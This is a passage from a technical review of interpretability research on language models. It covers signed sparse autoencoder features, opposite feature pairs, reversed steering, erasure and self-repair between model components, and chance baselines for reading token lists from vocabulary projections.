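*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids signed features. It keeps the largest values rather than the largest absolute values, so that each active feature writes along its own direction and has one meaning.

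### Half as many features

Wieciech and colleagues' own design, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, allows each feature's activity to be positive or negative. It measures how far the activation points along the feature's direction, sets the activity to zero if the result falls within a learned range around zero, and otherwise keeps the sign and rescales the size.

The main argument for it is economy. Suppose an ordinary SAE needs H features, and a fraction p of them belong to exactly opposite pairs. Each pair can share one signed feature, so the number of features needed falls to

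H(1 − p/2)

If a fraction p = 0.2 of 16,384 features have opposites, about 3,277 features can be merged into about 1,638 signed ones, reducing the total to about 14,746. If every feature had an opposite, the total would halve. Each signed feature needs three extra parameters, but for activations with 2,048 dimensions, signed features use fewer parameters overall once p exceeds about 0.3%.

The team tested the design on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, using the output of a feed-forward layer, the output of an attention layer and the residual stream in each model. A signed SAE with 16,384 features reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768. The share of variance explained differed by at most 0.025, and at a typical level of sparsity the signed SAE matched or beat the gated one in three of the six cases.

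Many of the ordinary SAE's features were never active, which weakens this result as evidence that almost every feature has an opposite. For Pythia-1B's feed-forward layer, 73.7% were dead, which left about 8,600 working features, fewer than in the signed SAE. When both types had 16,384 features, the signed SAE explained more variance at the two feed-forward layers, about the same in Pythia's residual stream and slightly less in the other three cases.

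Wieciech and colleagues also measured the share of signed features that made real use of both signs. It ranged from 3.9% to 76.7%, depending on the place in the model and the size of the SAE. They warn that this measures only how the SAE uses its capacity, because the SAE may have packed two unrelated things into one feature.

They therefore ran a blinded audit of what the two sides of each feature meant. Features whose sides had a nameable opposition were rare in their own SAE and in all the others they tested. Even their motivating example is not an obvious contrast. One side of the feature is active on text about the education-reform group Parent Revolution, and the other on text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch.

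Two other results went against the design's assumptions. Letting the two signs have different scales made almost no difference, so the team recommends the simpler symmetric version. The full-width version also failed in SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, explaining essentially none of the variance at a sparsity level where every other type explained at least 99%. Different starting settings prevented this failure.

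Interventions gave a more positive result. Turning a single signed feature up or down moved the model's behaviour in opposite directions, but a pair of "opposite" ordinary features did not work as a two-way control. So a direction can have opposite effects at its two ends even when nobody can name the concepts at those ends as opposites.

### Opposite pairs among frequently active features

Ordinary SAEs sometimes learn two features with nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that such pairs are common among "dense" features (those active on more than 10% of tokens). They mostly studied the Gemma 2 2B SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs.

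An SAE feature has two vectors: an encoder vector that determines when it is active and a decoder vector that it adds to the reconstruction. To find pairs, the team compared feature i with every other feature j and kept the highest value of

cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ)

If both cosines are −0.97, the product is 0.94. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, but the team checked and found none. Most dense features scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs. But it involves only a small part of each SAE. Near the end of Gemma 2 2B, about 100 of the 16,384 features are dense.

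The earlier paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that two dense features of GPT-2 Small, one for the first position in a text and one for repetition, always had an opposite. The less active member of each pair looked uninterpretable, and the paper conjectured that SAE training had produced it to cancel mistaken activity in the other. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from training by removing the subspace they span from the model's activations and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary directions had no such effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model. This doesn't show that both members of each pair have a meaning of their own.

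Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains the pairs as a consequence of what SAEs optimise, using data that vary along a single line. For example, if a quantity is spread evenly between −1 and 1, an SAE could put its constant b at −1 and use one feature to measure the distance from there, with an average activity of 1. Or it could put b at 0 and use two opposite features, with an average total activity of 0.5. Training penalises activity, so it favours the pair. If the quantity is instead 0 on 95% of tokens and 1 on the rest, one feature with an average activity of 0.05 is enough. A pair therefore suggests that a quantity often varies both above and below some typical value, but that quantity need not be a contrast between two concepts.

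What Sun and colleagues found the dense features tracking fits this explanation:

- **Position:** some features follow the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. "Near the start" and "far from the start" are real opposites, although neither is a group of tokens.
- **Uncertainty:** the combined activity of one pair closely follows the entropy of the model's prediction. The features in this class mostly promote fragments that were rare in training, so their token lists hide what they do.
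- **First letters:** some features raise or lower a large group of tokens with the same first letter, such as "R". Everything else in the vocabulary is the only natural opposite of such a group.
- **The current topic:** in one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference.

Other classes followed parts of speech and the direction in which activations vary most, but more than half of the dense features remained unexplained.

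The topic pairs show how a direction can have two meaningful ends even though neither end has a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma towards each end, then asked another language model whether the continuation was more like earlier passages where one end was active or earlier passages where the other was. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes were towards the intended end. For the pairs they examined in detail, the judge could not choose in 2–5% of cases when it was shown passages from the same text, and in 53–80% of cases when the passages came from other texts. A single negative list would be of little use for such a pair, because the contrast changes from one text to the next.

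People sometimes call one member of such a pair the other's "anti-feature", but the word has no settled definition. Sun and colleagues use the term "antipodal pairs", and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses "opposite latent". Both terms describe directions, whereas "anti-feature" can also suggest an opposite meaning or a feature that cancels another. A cosine of −0.99 supports only the claim that the two directions are nearly opposite.

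### Opposite meanings without opposite directions

If the two ends of a direction are usually opposite concepts, features with opposite meanings should point in opposite directions. In 2025, researchers tested this on Gemma Scope features from layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using the features' automatic labels to find 20 pairs of opposites. On average, the cosine between paired features was about the same as between randomly chosen features.

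The most opposed pairs of directions also had little relation in meaning. In layer 10, a feature for the word "Great" in titles was almost exactly opposite to one for questions about converting measurements (cosine −0.99). A feature for recipes was opposite to one for descriptions of baseball games (−0.92).

The second result is less certain because the labels may be unreliable. Many of the most opposed features are probably dense, since dense features often come in pairs, and Sun and colleagues found that explanations of one dense feature changed with the texts used to write them. Two unrelated labels could therefore be poor descriptions of a single axis.

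The first result also leaves room for an axis. Suppose e represents "this is about an emotion" and v represents how pleasant the emotion is. A "happy" feature might point along e + v and a "sad" feature along e − v. If e and v are perpendicular and equally long, then

(e + v) · (e − v) = ‖e‖² − ‖v‖² = 0

The two features are perpendicular even though the model has an axis for pleasantness, because that axis is the difference between the features rather than either feature's own direction. The negative list of "happy" would then mix unpleasant words with words unrelated to emotion. So the test is strong evidence against reading a single feature's negative list as the opposite concept, but only weak evidence against the existence of axes.

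A network can also save space by storing unrelated concepts in opposite directions. Suppose it has one dimension for two rare features, say legal citations and recipes. It can store a citation as +1 and a recipe as −1, then recover the first as max(h, 0) and the second as max(−h, 0), where h is the stored value. This fails only when both occur together and cancel, which happens on 0.01% of tokens if each appears independently on 1%. The arrangement works well because the features rarely occur together, whether or not they are related in meaning.

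*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows how this can mislead researchers. It describes SAEs trained on a toy model whose true features were known, some of which shared an axis in this way. The SAEs learned one direction for each shared axis. One true feature had a cosine of −0.9997 with an SAE direction, a near-perfect match except for the sign. The SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present, and removing the SAE feature had no specific effect on the true one. Across two SAEs, five such pairs accounted for every feature that looked correctly recovered but had no causal effect. A more accurate SAE would not help, since it would only match the shared axis more exactly.

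A signed SAE would probably store two unrelated features as the two ends of one direction. This could explain why Wieciech and colleagues found many features that used both signs but few whose signs had opposite meanings.

### Steering in reverse

Steering offers another test. If a direction has opposite concepts at its ends, subtracting it should produce the opposite behaviour. The vocabulary projection can't test this, because reversing a direction reverses every effect automatically:

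uₜ · (−d) = −(uₜ · d)

Only the running model can show whether the reversed direction does anything meaningful. The researchers who compared the Gemma Scope features also steered Gemma with a "happy" and a "sad" feature from layer 20. They gave it the prompt "How are you?" and had another model judge 20 responses for each setting, although their counts for "happy − sad" add up to only 19:

| Added to the activations | Happy | Sad | Shifted from one to the other | No effect |
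|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 7 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| sad | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| −happy | 3 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| −sad | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| happy − sad | 11 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| sad − happy | 0 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Subtracting "happy" mostly did nothing and made only two responses sad. The combinations had the strongest effects, as one would expect if the axis is the difference between the two features. But with 20 responses per setting, the increase from 7 happy responses to 11 could easily be chance.

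A model can also describe a direction in words. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) did this for SAE features and then reversed their directions. The description "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". These are selected examples, but they show that a reversed direction can give a related meaning instead of an opposite one.

The negative list itself can cause trouble when researchers subtract a direction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in layer of labelled concepts. Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the logits of publishing words, as intended, but raised unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Such tokens can come to dominate the text. The remedy is to subtract only the positive effects:

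new logit of t = old logit of t − s · max(aₜ, 0)

Here aₜ is the concept's effect on token t, and s is the strength of the suppression. If aₜ is 0.5 for "journal" and −0.3 for "breakpoints", a strength of 10 lowers "journal" by 5 and doesn't change "breakpoints". Plain subtraction would also raise "breakpoints" by 3. The fix discards the negative list, which would be a poor choice if the list usually contained the opposite concept.

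Making a behaviour disappear does not show that the negative side is the opposite concept. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) multiplied the features behind an answer by −2 while strengthening the features for a different answer. Most often, the original answer vanished but the new one did not appear. Disrupting enough of the features that support an answer will remove it whatever those features represent, so a useful test must also check whether the opposite behaviour appears.

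Subtracting a direction sometimes has the opposite effect to adding it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studied directions for behaviours such as sycophancy and measured how they changed the success rate of attacks on a model's safety training. Directions that raised the rate when added lowered it when subtracted, and the reverse, by roughly similar amounts. For larger models, however, the effects were often asymmetric when the attack inserted a prefix. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that some directions slightly improved Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score when added weakly, and that reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The gain therefore depended on the direction and would not have come from just any small disturbance, but a lower score on a knowledge test does not show that the reversed direction represents the opposite concept.

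*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest example of uneven effects from reversing neurons, though in a model that generates protein sequences rather than text. For GRAVY, a score for how strongly a protein repels water, reversal produced the complete opposite of the normal effect. For a measure of instability, it had no clear effect. For molecular weight, reversing either the "low" or the "high" neurons made the proteins heavier. So even when a property has two obvious ends, as weight does, reversing the neurons for one end need not produce the other.

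Choosing both ends in advance doesn't guarantee a reliable direction either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built directions from contrasting examples using seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The directions from all seven types worked on average, but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the activations for the two sides were well separated. Researchers can check this separation before they describe a direction as an axis.

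### Directions with two meaningful ends

The case for reading both ends of a direction as concepts is strongest when the direction is built from two contrasting sets of texts, the sets are well separated, and steering works both ways. The negative end then represents whatever the second set contained, which may differ from the natural opposite of the first. If the second set is only "texts without praise", there may be no single concept at that end. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) broke down a direction for praise into SAE features. The positive features were about encouragement and good wishes, while the negative ones included crime terms, humour and possessive pronouns. Using more of the negative features made steering less effective.

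Dense pairs that follow position or uncertainty also qualify, because they match a quantity that researchers can measure independently and see vary in both directions. That match is the evidence, not the negative list. For a signed feature, the equivalent evidence is that the texts on each side form a coherent set and that the feature affects behaviour in each direction. The man/woman feature that Zhu and colleagues found has a coherent set on each side for the sentences they tried.

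The negative side of an ordinary sparse SAE feature can't be assumed to represent the opposite concept. The feature's activation is never negative, its opposite in meaning usually lies in some unrelated direction, and a feature that points the opposite way may be unrelated in meaning. Feature 2896 is a better candidate than most because both of its lists concern gender. But it seems to fire after words such as "he", where making words for women less likely would improve predictions even without a gender axis. The case would be stronger if a feature with nearly the opposite direction fired after "she", or if subtracting feature 2896 made GPT-2 write about women.

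## The case that negative effects are clean-up or compensation

A component can lower the same token's logit across many texts even though its function is not to suppress that token. Much of what layers write to the residual stream is useful only to other layers. A vector written for that purpose may happen to point partly along some token's unembedding row, in which case a later component that removes the vector also lowers that token's logit. Researchers call this removal erasure.

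The usual explanation for erasure is limited space in the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons and 144 attention heads, all writing to a stream with only 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that some components erase what earlier ones wrote.

Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit of "bottom", and a later head reads what the first one wrote and subtracts 1.8.

| | Early head | Later head |
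|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on "bottom" | +2.0 | −1.8 |
| Change in the logit after removing the head | −0.2 | +1.8 |

Together the heads raise "bottom" by only 0.2. Someone who looked at each head alone would conclude that the early head promotes "bottom" and the later head suppresses it. They would measure each head's effect correctly but misdescribe what the head does. Removing the later head doesn't expose the mistake, because the logit does rise by 1.8.

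The first row of the table comes from direct logit attribution, which is vocabulary projection applied to a component's output on a particular text. This method treats everything a component writes as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end.

### Six heads that remove another head's output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To track how much of a component's output b was still present in the stream a, they calculated the projection ratio:

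a · b / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if all of b remains and 0 if none does. A component that writes −b has a ratio of −1.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2) rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they typically removed 90.7% of its output.

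Components can write opposite vectors for unrelated reasons, so Janiak and colleagues also subtracted L0H2's output from the information that the six heads copy, while leaving it in the residual stream. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, and the six heads mostly stopped writing vectors opposite to L0H2's output. Their negative effect therefore depended on reading what L0H2 had written. The experiment doesn't show whether later layers reuse the space, as the lack-of-room explanation predicts.

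The cancellation was also visible in the logits. At every position in 30 texts, the team took the model's two most likely tokens and used direct logit attribution to measure how far L0H2 favoured one over the other. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two measurements had a correlation of −0.70 and a best-fit slope of −0.61, so on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

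Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts on which direct logit attribution misleads. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly prefers "bottom" to "top", and the method attributes part of this preference to L0H2. But L0H2's apparent contribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head cannot be using the information about the cupboard. They found the same for "State" after a mention of Michigan, "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist", and a double underscore in Python code. When they tested the heads with the largest apparent contributions to each prediction, those contributions did change with the text.

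The six erasing heads are just as easy to misread. They write the negative of L0H2's output, so direct logit attribution would show them lowering "bottom" relative to "top" on the cupboard prompt. A researcher could mistake them for heads that suppress the right answer, like the negative heads in GPT-2 Small. The team picked the four tokens because they align with L0H2's output, so the examples show that the method can fail but not how often it does. The study covers only one erased head in one small model.

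### Neurons that remove the current word

Voita and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that some neurons remove information. They studied Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that fire on just a few tokens regardless of the surrounding text. The largest model has 5,351 of them, and the tokens that activate each one are usually variants of the same word. Two of these neurons have the following effects:

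| Fires on | Among the most raised | Among the most lowered |
|---|---|---|
| "weather" | "patterns" 0.11, "conditions" 0.10 | "weather" −0.07, "bart" −0.08, "antry" −0.08 |
| "school" | "girl" 0.10, "boy" 0.09, "district" 0.09 | "School" −0.15, "SCHOOL" −0.15, "schools" −0.14 |

The raised tokens are plausible next words, as in "weather patterns" or "school district". The lowered ones are mostly the word the model has just read. "School" is rarely the next word after "school", so lowering its logit would do little to improve the prediction. Voita and colleagues interpret the decrease as a step in changing the residual stream from representing the current word to predicting the next one. If a model uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, removing the current word from the stream also lowers that word's logit.

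More than 80% of these neurons write vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them, compared with about half if the vectors were unrelated to those tokens. However, this evidence comes from the weights, and the team did not disable the neurons to check whether the current word then stays in the residual stream longer.

### Layers that partly undo the layer before

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar between whole layers of larger models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors that adjacent layers add to the stream pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was missing from GPT-2 and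 Microsoft's Phi models.

To check that the second layer was responding to the first, the team multiplied the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2, and the opposition grew roughly in proportion. They also estimated how the second layer responds to small changes along the fifty directions in which the first layer's contribution was strongest, which account for at least 15% of its variance. Many of these directions fell into two groups, one that the second layer cancelled almost completely and one that it strengthened by about half. The second layer therefore removes particular parts of the contribution instead of shrinking all of it.

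A lack of room doesn't explain this timing well. In GELU-4L, L0H2's output remained for a whole layer before the erasing heads removed it, which gave other components time to use it. When the next layer removes the information, only that layer can use it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that layers instead write several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. If they are right, an SAE trained on the stream at one layer will learn some features that the next layer removes, and neither the positive nor the negative list of such a feature would describe its effect on the output.

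*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) adds up all the direct contributions to the logit of the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against the token were typically seven times as large as the net result. If the net was +1, for example, components were adding 8 and subtracting 7. Oskin attributes most of the opposition to maintaining the residual stream, partly because three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the incoming stream, whatever token comes next. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, eight components were enough to produce the same token with everything else at that position set to zero. So the opposing contributions aren't needed to produce the top token, although they may still affect its probability. Thousands of small contributions unrelated to the token would also largely cancel, so the ratio alone is not evidence of erasure.

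### Self-repair

Erasure also complicates ablation. When researchers remove a component, later ones often compensate for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured every later layer's direct effect on the token the model had originally favoured.

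In some cases, a later attention layer raised the token's logit more than before, a response called the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B shows the effect even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and that had been proposed as the reason models learn to cope with missing parts.

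McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to show why an ablation alone can't distinguish these two responses. An early component normally writes u, and a later one responds to it:

| | Output normally | Output without the early component |
|---|---|---|
| The later component erases | u − u = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| The later component is a backup | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |

Removing the early component changes nothing in either row, because in the first its contribution never reaches the output and in the second its backup can replace it. Removal alone therefore makes the component look unimportant even in the second row, where the output depends on having either that component or its backup.

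Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed component's direct effect

Removing the early head in the "bottom" example lowers the logit by 0.2 and the head's direct effect by 2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−2) = 1.8. The logit falls less than the direct effect because the later head has nothing left to cancel, not because another component has taken over the early head's role. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure".

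Ablation can even give the wrong sign for a head's effect. If the later head normally subtracts 2.3 instead of 1.8, removing the early head raises the logit by 0.3. The early head then looks like a suppressor, although its direct effect is positive. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several models running on ordinary text. For some tokens, repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Repair was common in the later layers, but it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation.

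### Repair by rescaling

Some repair involves no response from any head or neuron. The final rescaling divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and all the other contributions to the logits become larger:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

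Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call this figure a rough guide. Entropy neurons change a model's confidence through the same rescaling.

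Neurons in the last layer account for some of the rest. For a head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually been suppressing the correct token, and suppressed it less after the head was removed. Which neurons did this depended on the text. Even the neuron that did it most often was among the ten largest contributors for only 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. Averaging over many texts could therefore hide these negative effects.

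### Copy suppression as a source of repair

McDougall and colleagues measured how much self-repair comes from GPT-2 Small's two negative heads. They used the Mary and John task and removed the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. For each later head c, they compared its contribution to the gap between the two names' logits before the removal (x_c) and after it (y_c). The head's share of the repair is

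(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

For example, if a head's contribution changes from −2.0 to −0.5 and the changes in all later heads add up to 3, its share is 50%. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. Once the name movers stopped predicting "Mary", the two heads had less to suppress.

"Backup" heads also contributed to the repair. They raise the logit of a name they attend to, but attend to it less when the name movers are already copying it. Removing the name movers therefore made the backup heads more active and the negative heads less active, and both changes favoured "Mary".

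The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is ablated, the model still predicts the word that L10H7 would have suppressed, so L11H10 suppresses it more. Ablation can therefore understate the importance of suppressing heads as well as promoting ones.

### Dormant backups and constant opposition

Self-repair can be very large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing all three name movers from GPT-2 Small reduced the average gap between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57. By that measure, the heads mainly responsible for copying the answer account for only 11% of the gap.

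Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method removes each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and looks for heads whose removal matters more when the name movers are gone. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly found that compensation in that vision model depended on what the removed part had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

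Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components don't switch on in response to damage at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The team changed these neurons' activity in steps and measured how much other components supported the right answer:

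support = c + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal activity and −1 when they have the activity they would show for the opposite statement. The constants c and γ differ between components. A negative γ means the component supports the answer more as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those values were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the support at two intermediate values fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that such components oppose the core all the time and that an ablation merely releases this opposition.

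The two accounts can both fit the same component. If c is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, a component provides no support in the intact model and 0.5 when λ is 0. It would look like a dormant backup even though its support follows the same straight line throughout. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the naming task fitted a straight line with a negative slope.

One neuron in the study, from Llama 3 8B, shows how little even a readable negative list may reveal about a component's role. The tokens it lowers most are "lie", "lies" and "lying", while those it raises most are fragments such as "iller" and "rello". In the intact model, it worked slightly against the right answer for both true and false statements. It began to support the right answer once the team had reversed the core's signal strongly enough. The list correctly describes the neuron's output but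 doesn't show which answer that output will support. The study covers a single task, and the team chose components whose lists contained words about truth or falsehood, so other components may not have such a large share of negative slopes.

### Clean-up is still computation

A negative effect can still be meaningful. The six heads in GELU-4L perform a definite operation, and what they remove identifies the head they depend on. A positive or negative token list would not have revealed that connection. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict such connections from the weights alone, because components tended to respond more strongly to a core neuron's output vector when their input weights matched it better.

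A component that erases another component's output is often best described by naming that output, as in "removes what L0H2 wrote", instead of listing tokens. McGrath and colleagues warn that late feed-forward layers of this kind may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's own calculations. Labels based on the texts that activate a neuron would then fail to describe its function, even if its negative effect is strong and consistent.

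Erasure and suppression are also less distinct than they sound. L10H7 reads a prediction that earlier layers wrote and writes against it, much as the six heads do with L0H2's output. Removing the earlier output weakens the negative effect in both cases, so that test can't distinguish erasure from suppression. But L10H7 suppresses a word that the model is about to predict, and most of its benefit comes from its direct effect on the logits. The six heads cancel L0H2's preference for "bottom" over "top", which is equally strong in every text tested, so they are not correcting a prediction about the cupboard.

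## How large a negative effect chance alone produces

A negative list is evidence about a model only if it differs from the lists that meaningless directions produce. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of what chance produces, but real vocabularies differ from its assumptions in ways that tend to make meaningless lists look more impressive than it predicts.

### The lowest of fifty thousand values

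Let r be a direction of length 1 in a stream of d dimensions, equally likely to point anywhere. Its effect on token t is uₜ · r, where uₜ is the token's row of the unembedding. Averaged over many such directions, the effect is zero. The squares of r's d components add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, and the standard deviation of the effect is

|uₜ| / √d

where |uₜ| is the length of the token's vector. When d is in the hundreds or more, the effects closely follow a normal distribution.

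GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. If every token vector had a length of 4, a random unit direction would typically change a logit by 4/√768, or about 0.14. But tools print the most extreme changes, and the lowest of 50,257 independent normal values is usually about 4.2 standard deviations below the mean, with the tenth lowest about 3.55 below. A ten-token negative list would therefore run from about −0.61 to −0.51, and the positive list from about 0.61 to 0.51. The lowest token's cosine similarity with the direction would be about −0.15.

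Sorting also makes random values look orderly. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits of ten models and plotted the top 2,000 against the logarithm of their rank. A straight line explained over 99% of the variance, but it fitted sorted random values from a normal distribution about as well. Training changed the slope, which was about 0.2 in untrained models and 1.4–1.7 in trained ones. This difference may partly reflect larger logits, since doubling every logit doubles the slope.

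The values in the negative list of the Llama 3.1 8B feature for "negations and expressions of disagreement" are spaced about as they would be by chance. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. If their effects were random draws from a normal distribution, the five lowest would be about 4.4, 4.2, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.0 standard deviations below the mean. Scaled so that the first is −0.16, they would be −0.16, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.14. The values on Neuronpedia are −0.16, −0.15, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14. On the same scale, the 0.22 for "nevertheless" is about 6 standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one random direction in 5,000 would have any effect that high. This comparison can't prove that the negative list is noise, because the scale comes from the list itself. Someone with all the feature's effects could calculate the standard deviation directly.

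### A threshold for a single token

Most directions in a trained model are not random, so it is more useful to ask how strongly a direction must point along one token's vector before that token stands out from chance. Olli Tuomi answers this with a "visibility threshold", which *Contrastive Projection* takes from a companion paper, *A visibility threshold for top-k logit-lens readouts* (2026).

Let f be the squared cosine between the direction and the token's vector. This is the share of the direction's squared length that lies along the token. Assume that the remaining share, 1 − f, points at random. Among V tokens, counting both ends of the ranking, the best chance match is about √(2 ln(2V)) standard deviations from zero. As a squared cosine, that is 2 ln(2V)/d for a direction of length 1, and (1 − f) times as much for the remainder. The token is level with the best chance match when

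f = (1 − f) · 2 ln(2V)/d

Solving for f gives the threshold:

f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

Tuomi gives 0.89% for Phi-2. The formula gives these values for four models mentioned so far:

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens | Threshold f* | As a cosine | Lowest cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50,257 | 2.9% | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 256,000 | 1.1% | 0.11 | −0.10 |
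| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 51,200 | 0.89% | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.60% | 0.08 | −0.07 |

The threshold depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the dimensions nearly halves it, whereas doubling the vocabulary raises 2 ln(2V), which is about 23 for GPT-2, by only 1.4. A cosine of −0.12 is therefore unremarkable at the bottom of a GPT-2 list but would be well beyond chance in Llama.

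The threshold suits examining a single direction, but it is too lenient for searching through thousands. In GPT-2 Small, about one random direction in ten has a token beyond the threshold at one end or the other. An SAE with 25,000 meaningless features would therefore have over 1,000 with such a token at the negative end. Multiplying V in the formula by the number of directions corrects for this, and raises GPT-2's threshold to 5.3%, or a cosine of 0.23.

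The threshold can also miss broad effects. If a direction lowers m tokens equally, and their vectors are perpendicular and account for the whole direction, each token's share is 1/m, which falls below GPT-2 Small's 2.9% threshold once m exceeds 34. A neuron that lowers hundreds of year tokens could exceed the threshold only because those tokens have similar vectors, so one direction can align with many of them at once.

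### "Delicious" and "fried"

Tuomi applied the threshold to the difference between two prompts. Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow". Tuomi subtracted one residual stream from the other to get a direction that separates the two meanings, then projected that direction onto the vocabulary.

At the word "was" in layer 24, "delicious" has a share of 1.9%, about twice the threshold. At the word "dog" in layer 5, "fried" ranks first with a share of only 0.6%, partly because its vector is long.

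Yet "fried" does reflect a distinction the model makes between food and animals. When Tuomi replaced the stream at "dog" after layer 2 with the one from the cold-dog prompt, the model continued with "panting heavily", and the probability of a food word coming next fell from 0.16 to almost zero. A simple classifier trained on clear cases such as "steak" and "poodle" also identified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with near certainty. A token below the threshold may therefore still reflect a real distinction, but its place on the list is weak evidence of one.

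A real direction can also produce a list made up entirely of junk tokens. When Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "the hot dog was", the difference at layer 20 was more than half as long as the difference between the hot-dog and cold-dog prompts. Its leading tokens were fragments such as "NEY" and "ENE". The direction reflects a real difference between the inputs, but that difference doesn't correspond to tokens in the vocabulary.

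Tuomi tried to strengthen weak signals by comparing "hot dog" with "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog", then averaging the five differences. Averaging preserves what the differences share and partly cancels unrelated parts. In Pythia-1.4B, this moved the best food word at "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3, with a share about 1.3 times the threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best rank improved from 60 to 20, but the share stayed below the threshold. The classifier separated food from animals almost perfectly in both models.

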